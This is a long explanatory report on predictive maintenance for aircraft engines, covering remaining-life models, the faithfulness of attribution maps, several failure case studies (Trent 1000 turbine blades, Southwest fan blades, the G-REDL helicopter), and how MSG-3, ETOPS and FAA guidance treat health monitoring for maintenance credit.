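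There is little evidence from real aircraft. The compressor study trained a Gaussian process, a statistical model that estimates its own uncertainty, on two compressors from one aircraft. Its 95% intervals covered 93.2%, 97.1% and 94.8% of the readings on three other compressors, two of them on a different aircraft. Each percentage comes from a single compressor, so the three are weak evidence of how well the intervals would cover readings from another. The model estimated remaining life as a fraction of total life, and the team converted it to hours using each compressor's known lifespan, which an airline would not have.

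In a wider test, the team held out each of 18 compressors in turn. On three of them, the average error was between 877 and 1,283 flight hours. All three had shown unusually weak trends early in life, so the team suggests widening the interval for compressors with such trends, which can be seen long before failure.

### What an attribution map shows

An interval gives the likely size of an error but doesn't explain the estimate. Many developers therefore add an attribution map, a grid with a row for each sensor and a column for each recent flight, coloured by how much each reading contributed to the estimate. The map describes only the model's behaviour, so a bright cell for exhaust temperature means that the reading affected the estimate, but it doesn't establish that a turbine is worn.

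Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Do RUL explanations hold up?*, tested in October 2026 whether such maps describe even the model correctly. They trained a convolutional network, an LSTM and a transformer on FD001 and FD003, using windows of 30 flights and a cap of 125, and compared three kinds of map:

- **Integrated Gradients** starts from a window in which every reading is at its average, which is zero after scaling, and moves to the actual window in 24 small steps. It adds up how sensitive the estimate F is to each reading xᵢ along the way, so the contribution is aᵢ = xᵢ · ∫₀¹ ∂F(s·x)/∂xᵢ ds.
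- **Occlusion** sets three flights of one sensor to the average and records how much the estimate changes.
- **Attention** uses the weights that the transformer gives to each flight. It can highlight a flight but not a sensor.

To test whether a map is faithful, the team replaced the 20% of cells that the map ranked highest with average readings. If those cells drive the estimate, it should change a lot. They also put only those cells into an otherwise average window, which should bring the estimate close to the original. To test stability, they added noise equal to 5% of each sensor's standard deviation, and separately trained a second LSTM from a different random start. They then measured how closely the cell rankings agreed, where 1 means identical.

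| Check on 40 FD001 engines | Integrated Gradients | Occlusion | Attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in estimate after deleting top cells (flights) | 35.8 | 35.3 | 12.6 |
| Gap from original estimate with only top cells (flights) | 11.7 | 10.7 | 39.1 |
| Agreement after adding noise | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Agreement between two trained networks | 0.63 | 0.56 | Not tested |

Attention maps were as stable under noise as the other maps but much less faithful, so stability does not show that a map is correct. On FD002 and FD004, which have six flight conditions, the team tested only Integrated Gradients and occlusion, on 20 engines each. Deleting the cells each method ranked highest moved the estimate by 35 to 42 flights for Integrated Gradients and by 52 to 61 for occlusion.

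These figures are better evidence of how the maps rank than of whether any of them can be trusted. Nguyen and colleagues report no result for deleting cells at random, so it is unclear how much of the 35-flight change comes from giving the network an unusual window. Occlusion also has an advantage in a deletion test because it builds its map by deleting cells. The attention map came from a different network than the other two, which may explain part of its poor result.

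Agreement between networks matters most in maintenance. When two LSTMs with the same design and training data were applied to the same engines, the explanations for their estimates differed noticeably, so an airline that retrains its monitor could find that the highlighted sensors change even though the engine has not.

### Approving a removal

Suppose an engineer receives a request to remove an engine within 20 flights, with an estimate of 45 flights remaining, a 90% lower bound of 22, and a map that highlights core speed and compressor pressure. The reliability of the bound depends on its calibration data. The engineer needs to know how many engines those data cover, whether developers kept all data from those engines out of training, and whether they include engines of this type, engines flown on similar routes, and engines close to failure.

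The map can help inspectors decide where to point the borescope first, but it is not a diagnosis. Nguyen and colleagues recommend filing three things with the work order: the model's accuracy on the standard test engines, the deletion results for the chosen map, and the agreement between separately trained networks. They advise against using attention to name a sensor.

A model with readable intermediate steps gives the engineer more to check. With the fuzzy tree of Henry and colleagues, an engineer could see that the damage scores had stalled on the unfamiliar fan faults. The estimates of remaining life were too long, but they still put each engine's flights in roughly the right order, with a rank correlation of 0.72. Such estimates might help an engineer decide which engine to inspect first, but not when to remove it.

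Approving an early removal needs less evidence than approving a delay. If the monitor is wrong, an early removal wastes flights and a shop slot. A delay depends on the bound being right for that engine, but the conformal guarantee holds only on average across engines.

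## Engines in service and the failures that monitors miss

Airlines already monitor their engines, but with much sparser data than the simulated benchmarks contain. Airliners have vibration sensors and sensors in the gas path and on the fuel and oil systems, and they record snapshots of the readings at set points in each flight. The PHM Society says in the description of its 2025 contest that commercial aircraft typically record up to eight snapshots per flight, in phases such as take-off, climb and cruise.

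N-CMAPSS has one reading per second from each sensor, or thousands per sensor on each flight. The networks in CruiseBench need 256 consecutive seconds of cruise, so they could not run on snapshots. C-MAPSS, with one snapshot per flight, is closer to airline practice in this respect.

The events airlines want to predict are also much further apart than those in the simulations. The contest description gives typical upper limits of about 1,250 flights before a compressor wash, 6,000 before a turbine shop visit and 12,500 before a compressor shop visit. At five flights a day, 6,000 flights take more than three years.

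### How an alert reaches a person

An accident inquiry produced a detailed public description of this. The AAIB's *Air Accident Report* (2011), from Britain's Air Accidents Investigation Branch, concerns a Super Puma helicopter, registration G-REDL, whose main rotor gearbox broke up over the North Sea in 2009. The helicopter had a health and usage monitoring system (HUMS), which worked as follows:

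1. Eighteen vibration sensors covered the engines, gearboxes and airframe, and magnetic detectors caught metal chips in the oil.
2. During steady cruise, an onboard computer reduced the vibration signals to numbers called condition indicators and stored them on a data card. Covering every gearbox component took about 30 minutes.
3. Staff on the ground downloaded the card, usually once a day, and software there compared some of the indicators with thresholds.
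4. A member of staff acknowledged the results of each flight. After an alert, the operator could send a form to the helicopter manufacturer's specialists, who had no direct data link and relied on emailed screenshots and occasional copies of the database.

If vibration passed a threshold in flight, nobody knew until after landing. The industry treated the monitoring system as an aid to maintenance, and the manufacturer did not regard it as the main way to detect gearbox damage.

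### Tests on real fleets

Researchers who test a method on real engines usually lack the ground truth that a simulator provides. Brasco and colleagues had three years of snapshots from one engine type at several airlines, but no maintenance logs, so they wrote an algorithm to find the sudden drops in the exhaust temperature residual that probably mark maintenance. On several engines, it found 80 to 90% of the drops that a person could see on the graph, with very few false detections. Because the person was looking at the same data, this agreement can't establish that mechanics had worked on the engine.

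Their method suits slow wear but would hide many faults. The team discarded the extreme values of each variable as outliers, which could remove the readings of a failing engine. It also condensed each engine's history to about one point per 150 flights. An engine in N-CMAPSS can go from onset to failure in 40 flights, so a single point would cover its whole decline.

Between maintenance events, straight, quadratic and exponential curves fitted the real residuals almost equally well. The team chose the straight line because earlier work had found that engines lose temperature margin at a fairly constant rate after their first flights. The data therefore don't show whether damage accelerates in real engines as it does in the simulators. Airlines may have repaired these engines before any acceleration became visible.

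None of the C-MAPSS or N-CMAPSS studies described so far tested its learned model on an engine in airline service, so their error figures do not measure how accurate the models would be there. Rinehart and Simon's test on a real turbofan came closest to those conditions, but they had introduced the faults themselves, and such faults are easier to find than an unknown fault in a fleet.

### Why service records are hard to learn from

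Most service records end at a shop visit, and the date of that visit depends on wear, the availability of repair slots and spare engines, and the airline's caution. A model trained on those dates learns the airline's policy along with the engine's condition, so its estimates will be wrong if the policy changes.

Washing and repair interrupt the signal. Brasco and colleagues write the exhaust temperature residual as

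residual = αt + β − Σ nᵢδᵢ

where t is time, α is the rate of wear and β is the wear at the start. Each type of maintenance i restores δᵢ degrees and has happened nᵢ times. Suppose an engine has 20 °C of margin left and loses 0.005 °C per flight, and a wash every 1,000 flights restores 3 °C. Without further washes, the margin lasts 4,000 flights. If the washes continue, it lasts about 8,800. The sensor history is the same in both cases, so an estimate of remaining life has to include a maintenance plan.

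Shops also mix parts of different ages in the same engine. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Aviation Investigation Final Report* covers a Southwest Airlines engine that lost a fan blade in 2016. The engine had made 36,329 flights, but its fan blades had made 38,152 because they were first installed in another engine. No one was required to count flights for those blades, and Southwest began doing so only in 2015.

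Software that looks for sensor drift misses much of it. When Dahiya and Gupta repeatedly resampled the 84 engines in their simulated turbofan test, their detector flagged between 29 and 45% of faulty readings. They had set the alarm threshold so that 5% of readings from a separate group of engines exceeded it. If those engines had no faults, the example fleet with 2,000 engine-flights a day would get about 100 false sensor alerts daily at one reading per flight. Their system can also replace a suspect reading with an estimate from the other sensors. This usually reduces the error, but up to 7.7% of replacements in the resampled tests increased it.

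Routes and climates change the rate of wear. Brasco and colleagues grouped airlines by the climate of their main hub and related wear to passenger load and to the concentration of fine particles in the hub's air. Both factors mattered much less for airlines in equatorial climates than in dry ones. But each data point was an airline's average, and engines within one airline varied a good deal.

Zhan and colleagues note that fleet data rarely include what an engine has ingested. Their model estimates this from airport, season, altitude and taxi time. According to the figures they use, the fan and low-pressure compressor remove about 15 to 44% of the particles before the air reaches the high-pressure compressor, depending partly on humidity. Two engines with the same number of flights can therefore have quite different levels of fouling, and the reason would not appear in their records.

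Serious faults are very rare. Fox, Rossey and Raguet (2023), in *Fan Blade Fatigue Fractures in CFM56-7B Engines*, estimate that 356,000 fan blades had been delivered for that engine type by August 2018, with about 360 million flight hours. No blade had broken at the root before August 2016, and then two did in less than two years. A learning algorithm would have had two examples of the failure, and the records for both engines looked normal until the blade broke.

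### Turbine blades that failed before their predicted date

On 5 December 2017, an Air New Zealand Boeing 787 was climbing out of Auckland for Tokyo when one of its Rolls-Royce Trent 1000 engines began to lose speed. The crew shut it down and returned. The next day, the crew of another of the airline's 787s, bound for Buenos Aires, received over-temperature alerts for one engine during the climb. They reduced its thrust to idle and also returned. Nobody was hurt on either flight.

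*Interim report AO-2017-009* (2018), from New Zealand's Transport Accident Investigation Commission (TAIC), traced each event to a broken blade in the intermediate-pressure turbine, an extra stage in this engine type. Corrosion had started cracks in the part of the blade that fits into the turbine disc. Rolls-Royce already knew of six such failures worldwide and was replacing the blades with a new design, but it could not modify every engine at once.

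Rolls-Royce used a model of crack growth to decide which engines could wait. It based the model on fatigue theory and laboratory examination of blades that had failed or been removed. For each Trent 1000, the model used health-monitoring data to assess how and where the engine had flown, then predicted the flight at which a crack would reach a nominal failure point. Rolls-Royce subtracted a reserve from that prediction to set the removal date. European regulators had made removal by that date compulsory in April 2017.

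Both blades broke before the date. The table gives engine flights, with the removal flights worked out from TAIC's figures.

| | Tokyo flight | Buenos Aires flight |
|---|---|---|
| Blade broke at | 1,545 | 1,453 |
| Flights left until planned removal | 75 | 192 |
| Planned removal | 1,620 | 1,645 |
| Failure earlier than planned removal by | 4.6% | 11.7% |
| Planned removal with a 400-flight correction | 1,220 | 1,245 |

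An error of 12% would look good on a benchmark. Here it used up the whole reserve and more.

The monitoring data in this case measured the engine's exposure, and Rolls-Royce inferred the state of the cracks from that. TAIC describes no reading that showed a crack directly. The inference failed for Air New Zealand because Rolls-Royce had not adjusted its model for that airline. It could adjust the model for each operator, but it had sampled too few of Air New Zealand's blades to do so, and it had added no extra margin to allow for the lack of data. After the failures, it brought removal forward by 400 flights for Air New Zealand and made similar corrections for other operators with little data.

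With that correction, both engines would have been removed with 325 and 208 flights to spare. But Rolls-Royce chose it after seeing the failures, so this result is not an independent test of it.

TAIC and Rolls-Royce disagreed about the cause of the error. TAIC reported that the crack in the Tokyo engine was deeper than the model's critical crack, so the model may have assumed too slow a rate of growth. Rolls-Royce gave maximum crack depths of 6.2 and 5.9 mm, considered them consistent with the model, and did not change the model's basic form. If Rolls-Royce was right about depth, the cracks must have started earlier or grown faster at this airline than the model predicted. Adjusting the model for each operator allows for this difference but does not explain its cause.

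In December 2017 the European regulator also added a protection that did not depend on the model, by ordering airlines not to fit two of the specified engines with high flight counts to the same aircraft. If one engine fails, the other has to work harder, and Air New Zealand had permission to fly routes up to 330 minutes from a diversion airport. By October 2020, airlines had the new blades in 99% of the flying fleet, according to TAIC's *Commission resolution to close inquiries* (2020).

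### A fan blade that cracked for 20,000 flights

On 17 April 2018, a fan blade broke in the left engine of Southwest Airlines flight 1380, a Boeing 737 climbing through about 32,000 feet. Parts of the engine's inlet and cowling came off, and fragments struck the wing, the fuselage and a cabin window. One passenger died. In August 2016, a blade on another Southwest 737 had broken in much the same way, but no one was injured.

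The flight recorders show no warning before either failure. According to the NTSB's first update (reposted by air101, 2018), the 2018 crew saw no sign of a problem on the climb until the readings from the left engine all dropped simultaneously and vibration increased. In 2016, the climb was uneventful until the cockpit microphone picked up a bang. Within four seconds, the fan slowed from 99% to 39% of its rated speed.

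The cracks were much older. Fatigue leaves fine ridges on the fracture surface, roughly one per flight in these blades. Fox and colleagues counted them at different depths on the 2016 blade and fitted a formula for their density, 9,030·x^(−0.656) ridges per inch, where x is the depth in inches. Adding up the ridges between two depths gives the number of flights the crack took to grow that far. The table applies their formula, starting from a crack about 0.01 mm deep. The final row is their estimate for the last stage, where the ridges were no longer countable.

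| Flights of growth | Crack depth |
|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0.5 mm |
| 10,000 | 2.6 mm |
| 14,000 | 5.8 mm |
| 15,000 | 17.7 mm, blade breaks |

During those 15,000 flights, the crack was in the blade's root, which sits in a slot in the fan disc, out of the airflow, so it could not change the pressures and temperatures that gas-path sensors measure. A coating also hid it from mechanics who inspected the blade by eye. Mechanics had taken the blades out for lubrication 13 times since 2007. At the last of these, in November 2015, the crack was already nearly 6 mm deep, judging by marks that the lubrication probably left on the fracture surface.

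The NTSB found that the blade was missing enough of its coating for the maintenance manual to require an overhaul within 50 flights, but could not determine how long the damage had been there.

The crack that broke the blade in 2018 had been growing for about 20,000 flights. When a shop overhauled the blade in 2012, 10,712 flights before it broke, the crack was about 9,300 flights old. The shop inspected the blade with fluorescent dye and found no crack. The NTSB staff's slides for the board's public meeting, *Left Engine Failure and Subsequent Depressurization* (2019), conclude that the dye probably could not have revealed the crack.

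After the 2016 failure, the engine's maker, CFM, introduced eddy-current inspection and an ultrasonic inspection that works through the coating. Eddy-current inspection uses a changing magnetic field to induce electric currents in the metal and detects how a crack disturbs them. The early inspections gave priority to blades with the most flights since overhaul, but an overhaul does not remove a crack that the shop has missed. The blades on flight 1380 had made 10,712 flights since overhaul, compared with 17,956 for the 2016 blades, so this rule would have given them lower priority. Fox and colleagues report that inspectors later gave priority to the oldest blades. By August 2019, inspectors had found 15 more cracked blades, with cracks much smaller than those in the two that broke.

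### One chip of metal

G-REDL is the closest of these cases to a test of alarm-based monitoring, because the helicopter had a mandatory monitoring system that produced an alert. On 1 April 2009, it was carrying oil workers to Aberdeen when its main gearbox failed and the rotor separated, killing all 16 people on board. A fatigue crack had broken one of the eight planet gears, which are small gears in the gearbox stage that slows the rotation before it reaches the rotor.

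On 25 March, 36 flying hours before the accident, maintenance staff saw an alert for a metal chip in that part of the gearbox, according to the Flight Safety Foundation. They found the particle but did not recognise that it came from a failing gear. The manual told them to open the module if they found particles. According to the Institution of Mechanical Engineers (IMechE), nobody examined the ring of magnets inside the gearbox that day or afterwards. The magnets were there to catch debris, so they also kept it from reaching the detector.

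No further sign of damage appeared before the accident, and AAIB investigators found several reasons why the monitor was unlikely to provide one:

- **Thresholds.** Only 18 of the 98 condition indicators for that part of the gearbox had alarm thresholds, and none of those covered bearings. The investigators thought that the crack had probably started in the planet gear's bearing surface.
- **Resolution.** One vibration sensor covered both stages of planet gears, and the system analysed each stage's gears as a group, so it could not single out one bad gear.
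- **Wrong settings.** The software used incorrect speed ratios for the bearings, which made one type of bearing analysis invalid. Since a modification in 2007, it had also taken data for the first-stage bearings from a sensor that now sat on a different gearbox.
- **Lost alerts.** If the data card did not close properly after a flight, the ground software displayed no alerts for it, although the data were on the card. Operators had met this problem before, but G-REDL's operator did not know its full consequences until the investigation.

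A better detection algorithm would still have had most of these problems, since none of them is a weakness of the algorithm itself. A test on clean data files would not have found them.

Fixing them might not have been enough. In April 2016, a second-stage planet gear failed in a related helicopter, an EC225, in Norway, killing all 13 people on board. The AAIB notes that the two types use the same gears in this part of the gearbox. The FAA's *Airbus Helicopters EC 225 LP Super Puma* describes the gearbox failure as sudden and without warning.

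### Warnings that came in time

In July 2010, mechanics doing routine maintenance on G-REDN, another helicopter of the same type and operator, found metal particles on the chip detectors of its main gearbox and rotor head. The helicopter was on the ground, so the operator could act. Investigators then found that the data card problem had occurred again. The particles were found because a person looked at the detectors, which is a good argument for keeping manual checks alongside automated ones. Chips are evidence of wear, but one find is not enough to determine how close a gear was to breaking.

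The exhaust temperature margin gives airlines a usable warning of gas-path wear. The FAA relied on this margin in its 2008 directive on engines at risk of stalling.

The over-temperature alerts on the Buenos Aires flight came after the blade had broken. They were useful to the crew, who needed to reduce thrust, but were too late for planning maintenance.

### What gas-path readings can show

A fault is visible in gas-path data if it changes how air and gas move through the engine, or how much work a module does, while there is still time to act.

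| Problem | Gas-path readings | Other ways to find it |
|---|---|---|
| Fouled or eroded compressor, worn turbine | Gradual drift | Borescope inspection |
| Loss of stall margin | Indirect evidence from exhaust temperature | Simulation of the engine |
| Crack in a fan blade root | Normal until the blade breaks | Ultrasonic or eddy-current inspection |
| Crack in a turbine blade root | Normal until the blade breaks, or nearly so | Crack-growth model, examination of removed blades |
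| Flaw in the metal of a disc or seal | Normal until the part breaks | Inspection, or replacement of suspect parts |
| Damaged gear or bearing | Usually little or no change | Metal chips, vibration |

Gas-path data can still help predict cracking because they show how hard an engine has worked, and Rolls-Royce used them this way. Such predictions depend on the crack-growth model and on examining enough blades from each airline.

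This division also affects how researchers should score monitors on real fleets. *Pneuma* uses a warning period of 100 flights before each documented fault, which is reasonable for a worn turbine. For a cracked fan blade, though, the gas-path readings on those flights would be the same as a healthy engine's. A detector that stayed silent would be marked wrong for missing something its sensors could not measure, and one that raised an alarm would get credit for a lucky guess. Fleet tests need to report results separately for each type of fault, including those the sensors cannot detect.

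## How maintenance rules use engine monitoring

Engine rules guard against cracked and flawed parts with design limits, fixed service lives and inspections, none of which depends on monitoring. Monitoring has a legal role in two main situations. Airlines must monitor their engines if they fly twin-engine aircraft far from the nearest suitable airport, and they may apply to replace a scheduled maintenance task with monitoring.

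### Hazardous failures

Regulators must approve an engine type before airlines can use it. Section 33.75 of the US rules, reprinted by LegalFix, requires the manufacturer to predict that hazardous engine effects will be "extremely remote", with a rate of 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁹ per engine flight hour. These effects include debris bursting out of the casing, an uncontrolled fire and the engine separating from the aircraft. The FAA rewrote the section in 2007 to make it consistent with the specifications of the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), whose corresponding paragraph is CS-E 510.

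If the example fleet's 2,000 engine-flights a day last two hours each, the upper end of the range allows one hazardous effect about every seven years, and the lower end allows one about every 700 years. Loss of thrust alone counts as a minor effect, so the rules allow it far more often. The principle, according to FAA guidance, is that events with more severe effects must be less likely.

The two fan blade failures on Southwest's 737s show that such a rate can offer little reassurance. If the fleet's 360 million flight hours are engine hours, the two failures amount to about 6 per billion hours. That is within the range, but the limit applies to all causes combined. The failure rate also rises as parts age, which an average over the fleet's whole service hides.

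Manufacturers may rely on inspections at set intervals or on extra instruments to make this prediction. If they do, they must list and justify them in the safety analysis, so a monitor can be part of the safety case for an engine type before the engine enters service.

### Parts with a fixed life

The FAA's *Engine life-limited parts* (2022) reproduces section 33.70, which requires a maximum number of flight cycles for every rotor or major static part whose failure is likely to have a hazardous effect. These parts typically include discs, hubs, shafts and high-pressure casings. According to the FAA, fatigue has caused high-pressure casings to burst and catch fire.

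FAA guidance (2022) defines a rotating part's life limit as the minimum number of flights needed to start a crack about 0.030 inches long and 0.015 inches deep (0.8 by 0.4 mm). Normal sensor readings do not extend this limit. The rule (text at RisingUp) also requires manufacturers to assess how well the part tolerates flaws from its material, manufacture or service.

A part can last for many flights after a crack reaches the depth in this definition. The blade that broke on a Southwest flight in 2016 was not a life-limited part, but by Fox and colleagues' formula, its crack reached that depth more than 10,000 flights before the break.

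Monitoring data can still affect how much of a part's life is counted as used. The FAA's advisory circular AC 43-218, *Operational Authorization of Integrated Aircraft Health Management Systems* (2022), refers readers to a separate policy on usage-based lifing, which counts the life each part has used according to how hard it has worked. If a full-thrust flight used one cycle of life and a gentler one used 0.7, a disc that had flown 5,000 of each would have used 8,500 cycles instead of 10,000. As in Rolls-Royce's crack-growth model, the data measure only the disc's exposure.

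### How airlines get their list of tasks

Most other scheduled maintenance comes from a decision method called MSG-3. Rajamani, in *Guidance for the Certification and Continued Airworthiness of IVHM Functions for Aviation*, traces it to the late 1960s, when the industry wanted a safe but affordable way to maintain the Boeing 747. Before then, maintenance practices were not standardised. A major structural inspection took 4 million working hours on the older, smaller DC-8 and 66,000 on the 747.

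Working groups of manufacturers, airlines and regulators apply the method to each system on a new aircraft. *Regulatory pathways to certifiable condition based maintenance solutions in aviation* (Meissner, Pohya and colleagues, 2025) describes two steps. The group first sorts each possible failure by whether the crew would notice it and whether it affects safety, operations or only cost. It then looks for a maintenance task that would work against that failure and sets how often to do it. The engine examples in the table are illustrations.

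| Task | Purpose | Possible engine example |
|---|---|---|
| Lubrication or servicing | Keep the item in its designed condition | Topping up the oil |
| Operational or visual check | Find a hidden function that has already failed | Testing a backup igniter |
| Inspection or functional check | Find deterioration before failure | Borescope inspection of turbine blades |
| Restoration | Return the item to a set standard | Overhauling a pump at a fixed age |
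| Discard | Replace the item at a fixed age | Replacing a filter |
| No task | Let the item fail if that is safe and cheap | A sensor with a working duplicate |

A health monitor most naturally replaces an inspection or a functional check, because all three are meant to detect deterioration. It cannot replace servicing tasks such as topping up the oil.

The groups' work leads to a Maintenance Review Board report, which lists the scheduled tasks. The manufacturer lists mandatory items, including life-limited parts, in a separate Airworthiness Limitations Section. The manufacturer combines the two in a planning document, which each airline uses to write its own manuals.

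### The time between a detectable fault and failure

Meissner and colleagues explain that an inspection works only if it can reliably find reduced resistance to failure and leaves enough time to act. That time, called the fault-to-failure interval or P–F interval, runs from when a given method can first detect a fault to when the part fails or reaches its limit.

The made-up engine introduced earlier reaches its limit 400 flights after a turbine fault begins. If a borescope can first show the damage 100 flights after onset, the interval between detectable damage and the limit is 300 flights. The airline needs 50 flights to find a spare engine and a shop slot, so a finding is useful only in the first 250 flights of that interval. The next table assumes that each inspection finds visible damage 90% of the time and that misses are independent.

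| Flights between inspections | Inspections certain to fall within the useful 250 flights | Chance of missing the fault every time |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 1 | 10% |
| 125 | 2 | 1% |
| 83 | 3 | 0.1% |

In practice, damage that one inspector misses is probably harder than average for the next one to see, so the true chances are higher.

The same calculation gives the longest acceptable detection delay. To match inspections every 125 flights, a monitor must raise its alarm within 350 flights of onset for at least 99 faults in 100. The CUSUM described earlier took 275 flights on average to detect the slowest drift, but more than one fault in 100 could still take longer than 350.

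Engines also differ in how fast they fail. If the fastest reaches its limit 250 flights after onset, the longest acceptable detection delay falls to 200 flights. In N-CMAPSS, some engines fail 33 flights after onset, so even an immediate alarm would not give this airline the 50 flights of warning it needs.

The interval between a fault becoming detectable and the part failing depends on the detection method as well as the fault. According to Fox and colleagues' formula, the fan blade that broke in 2016 had about 5,000 flights left when its crack was 2.6 mm deep, so that would have been the interval for an ultrasonic inspection that reliably found cracks of that size. The interval for gas-path sensors was effectively zero.

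Regulators consider how a fault progresses to failure when they judge maintenance tasks. At a May 2025 meeting of the International Maintenance Review Board Policy Board (IMRBPB, 2025), through which national regulators agree on changes to MSG-3, an EASA representative argued that a measured check was not viable for a certain kind of leak because nobody could determine the curve from detectable fault to failure. A learned detector faces a similar difficulty if its developers don't know how long before failure it can detect a fault.

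### Monitoring on long flights from an airport

Twin-engine airliners need a special approval, known as ETOPS, to fly routes that go more than an hour's flight on one engine from a suitable airport. Section 121.374 of the US Code of Federal Regulations (2008 edition) requires an airline with this approval to have an engine condition monitoring programme to detect "deterioration at an early stage", so that the airline can act before deterioration affects safety.

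The programme must describe which parameters the airline monitors, how it collects and analyses the data, and how it takes corrective action. It must also ensure that each engine keeps enough margin for a long diversion with the other engine shut down, when it has to run harder for hours without exceeding its limits on shaft speed and exhaust gas temperature. An engine with 10 °C of exhaust gas temperature margin may be fine for ordinary flights but exceed its limit on such a diversion.

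This part of the law best suits gas-path monitoring because it concerns gradual wear and margins that sensors can measure. But it sets no maximum detection delay or false-alarm rate.

The same section limits how often engines may shut down in flight. An airline must investigate and report if its rate exceeds 0.05 shutdowns per 1,000 engine hours for diversions of up to 120 minutes, or 0.02 for the longest diversions. The stricter limit, one shutdown per 50,000 hours, is still 200 times the highest permitted rate of hazardous effects. The rules allow for a shutdown because the other engine can carry the aircraft to an airport, so they must also protect that engine's margin.

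Airlines build this programme by adding to their existing maintenance programme or the manufacturer's, according to *Continuous airworthiness maintenance program (CAMP) for two-engine ETOPS*, CustomsMobile's copy of the rule, checked in February 2026. To obtain ETOPS approval for a design, aircraft manufacturers must specify and validate procedures for engine condition monitoring, according to a later CustomsMobile page. Course material from the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) lists the European guidance, AMC 20-6, alongside the US section.

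### What a monitor needs to earn maintenance credit

Maintenance credit is formal permission to let a monitor replace, delay or lengthen the interval of a required task. The FAA treats a use as credited if the monitor is the only source of information for judging airworthiness or for changing a task's interval or scope. AC 43-218 describes how an airline gets permission:

1. The manufacturer, or whoever else holds the design approval, has the monitor certified for credit. Its documents state what the monitor is for, how often it must sample and transmit data, what standards the ground computers must meet, and what to do when data are missing.
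2. The airline names the fleet and the monitored systems, and writes procedures for alerts, training, data security and record-keeping.
3. It notifies its FAA office at least 90 days before it intends to use the monitor for credit.
4. The FAA issues an authorisation numbered D302.

The airline remains responsible even if it pays the manufacturer or another company to run the monitoring. Anyone who uses the monitor's data to judge whether an aircraft is airworthy must hold a mechanic's or repairman's certificate, so a data scientist without one could not make that judgement alone. If data go missing, the airline may have to return to the manual task. The airline also cannot use a monitor in place of a required inspection item, a check that only a specially authorised inspector may make.

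AC 43-218 recommends that airlines without a formal system for analysing their maintenance performance report each fault that a monitor was certified to find but missed, and each detection that a shop could not confirm. Collected across fleets, these reports would give real counts of misses and false alarms, which the public benchmarks lack.

The circular is guidance and does not bind airlines. Meissner and colleagues point out that it leaves the performance standards to the design approval holder without explaining how to show that they are good enough. They explain that this is difficult because an airline that wants to extend an inspection interval from 1,000 flights to 2,000 would have to wait 2,000 flights to test it directly, and nobody can plant dangerous faults in airliners to measure a detection rate.

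Standards from SAE International fill some of the gap. One of them, *A Process for Utilizing Aerospace Propulsion Health Management Systems for Airworthiness Credit*, covers engines. According to Meissner and colleagues, its ten-step process starts from how critical the failure is and compares the monitor with human inspectors. The standard does not prescribe how to measure the monitor's performance, and it leaves the applicant and the regulator to decide what integrity is required.

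### Safety tasks and the division of responsibility

The key document within MSG-3 is IP 180, an issue paper from 2018. After a working group has chosen a conventional task, IP 180 lets the group consider a monitor as an alternative. According to Meissner and colleagues, the group must check how much lead time an alert gives and whether the monitor is effective, but IP 180 does not specify how to establish effectiveness.

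IP 180 also lets a monitor replace only non-safety tasks, and none that covers a candidate certification maintenance requirement, a check that an aircraft's safety analysis may rely on to find hidden failures. IMRBPB's *Amendment to IP180 to clarify system features to be certified* (2021), known as IP 197, quotes this restriction.

AC 43-218 classes a failure as critical, and sets stricter requirements, when the monitor that guards against it is used to meet an ETOPS monitoring duty, an airworthiness limitation or an airworthiness directive. The 2008 directive on CFM56-5B engines shows why this category is needed, because faulty exhaust temperature readings could have left an engine at risk of stalling in service.

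IP 197 resolved a dispute over whether aircraft certification staff must approve the ground-based part of a monitoring system, where a learned model usually runs. Some participants thought that IP 180 required this, but the amended text asks the staff to certify only the features on the aircraft. Airbus proposed that the airline's national authority approve the methods used on the ground, without requiring the manufacturer to take part. Boeing proposed making the airline responsible for transmission and ground processing, with its authority's approval. The IMRBPB judged both proposals sound but too detailed to adopt in full.

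That division makes the airline responsible for a learned model, though the airline may know the least about how it was trained. It also leaves the airline's local authority to judge the method, though that authority may rarely have assessed a learned model. Standards for learned software address this gap, but IP 180 and AC 43-218 do not.

European rules place the same final responsibility on the operator. Meissner and colleagues cite rule M.A.201, which requires an aircraft's owner to keep it airworthy but allows the owner to contract out the work. Under M.A.302, an airline's maintenance programme and any later changes to it need approval, so an airline cannot remove an inspection without approval, even if its monitor seems reliable. Meissner and colleagues add that Europe has detailed guidance on monitors for helicopters but no equivalent for large aeroplanes.

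### Advisory and credited use of the same monitor

Suppose a working group has scheduled a borescope inspection every 250 flights to find a type of turbine wear that reduces efficiency but poses no safety risk. The airline also has a monitor that detects 80% of these faults in time, while the inspection detects 90%.

| | Advisory use | Credited use |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduled inspection | Continues | Stops |
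| After an alarm | Mechanics inspect early | Mechanics inspect |
| With no alarm | Mechanics inspect on schedule | Nobody inspects |
| When data are missing | Nothing changes | The scheduled inspection resumes |
| Faults missed, if the methods err independently | 2% | 20% |

The same monitor reduces missed faults from 10% to 2% in advisory use and doubles them in credited use. Only its alarms affect maintenance in advisory use, but in credited use the absence of an alarm does too, so the evidence has to cover the faults the monitor misses. The false-alarm rate matters in both uses because every alarm sends a mechanic to the engine.

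Advisory use is much easier to start because the FAA requires no authorisation for extra tasks that an airline sets itself and that do not affect airworthiness, such as washing a compressor early to save fuel. An airline may also act before the certified alert level is reached. AC 43-218 gives the example of replacing a brake at 5% wear remaining when the manufacturer's alert comes at 2%.

Most existing monitors are advisory in this sense. Rajamani explains that they reached airliners largely because they saved money and had no effect on safety, so their makers could introduce them with little attention to regulation.

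Engineers can easily cross this boundary out of habit. If they see no alarms for a year and start asking to postpone inspections, they are using the lack of alarms as evidence and need credit for it. Estimates of remaining life raise the same issue. If mechanics find damage beyond the limit in the maintenance manual, a model's estimate that the engine has 200 flights left does not allow it to keep flying.

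### Changes since 2025

MSG-3 now provides for health monitoring. Bentley (2025), writing for a training company, lists the extra level of analysis from IP 180 among the changes made in the 2018 and 2022 revisions. At the May 2025 meeting, the IMRBPB expected another revision that year. Boeing reported that regulators had approved Maintenance Review Board reports that include health monitoring, but considered it too early to judge how well the monitoring works. Airbus described its work as a trial phase and expected the first applications by the end of 2025, probably focused on future aircraft.

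Regulators at the meeting disagreed on how to classify a credited monitor. The EASA chairman called it "a new animal" that fits neither scheduled nor unscheduled maintenance, while a representative of the United Arab Emirates' authority saw it as a scheduled task with a continuous interval. The classification matters because under MSG-3 a scheduled task has an interval that regulators can review, but a model's performance can change whenever its developers retrain it.

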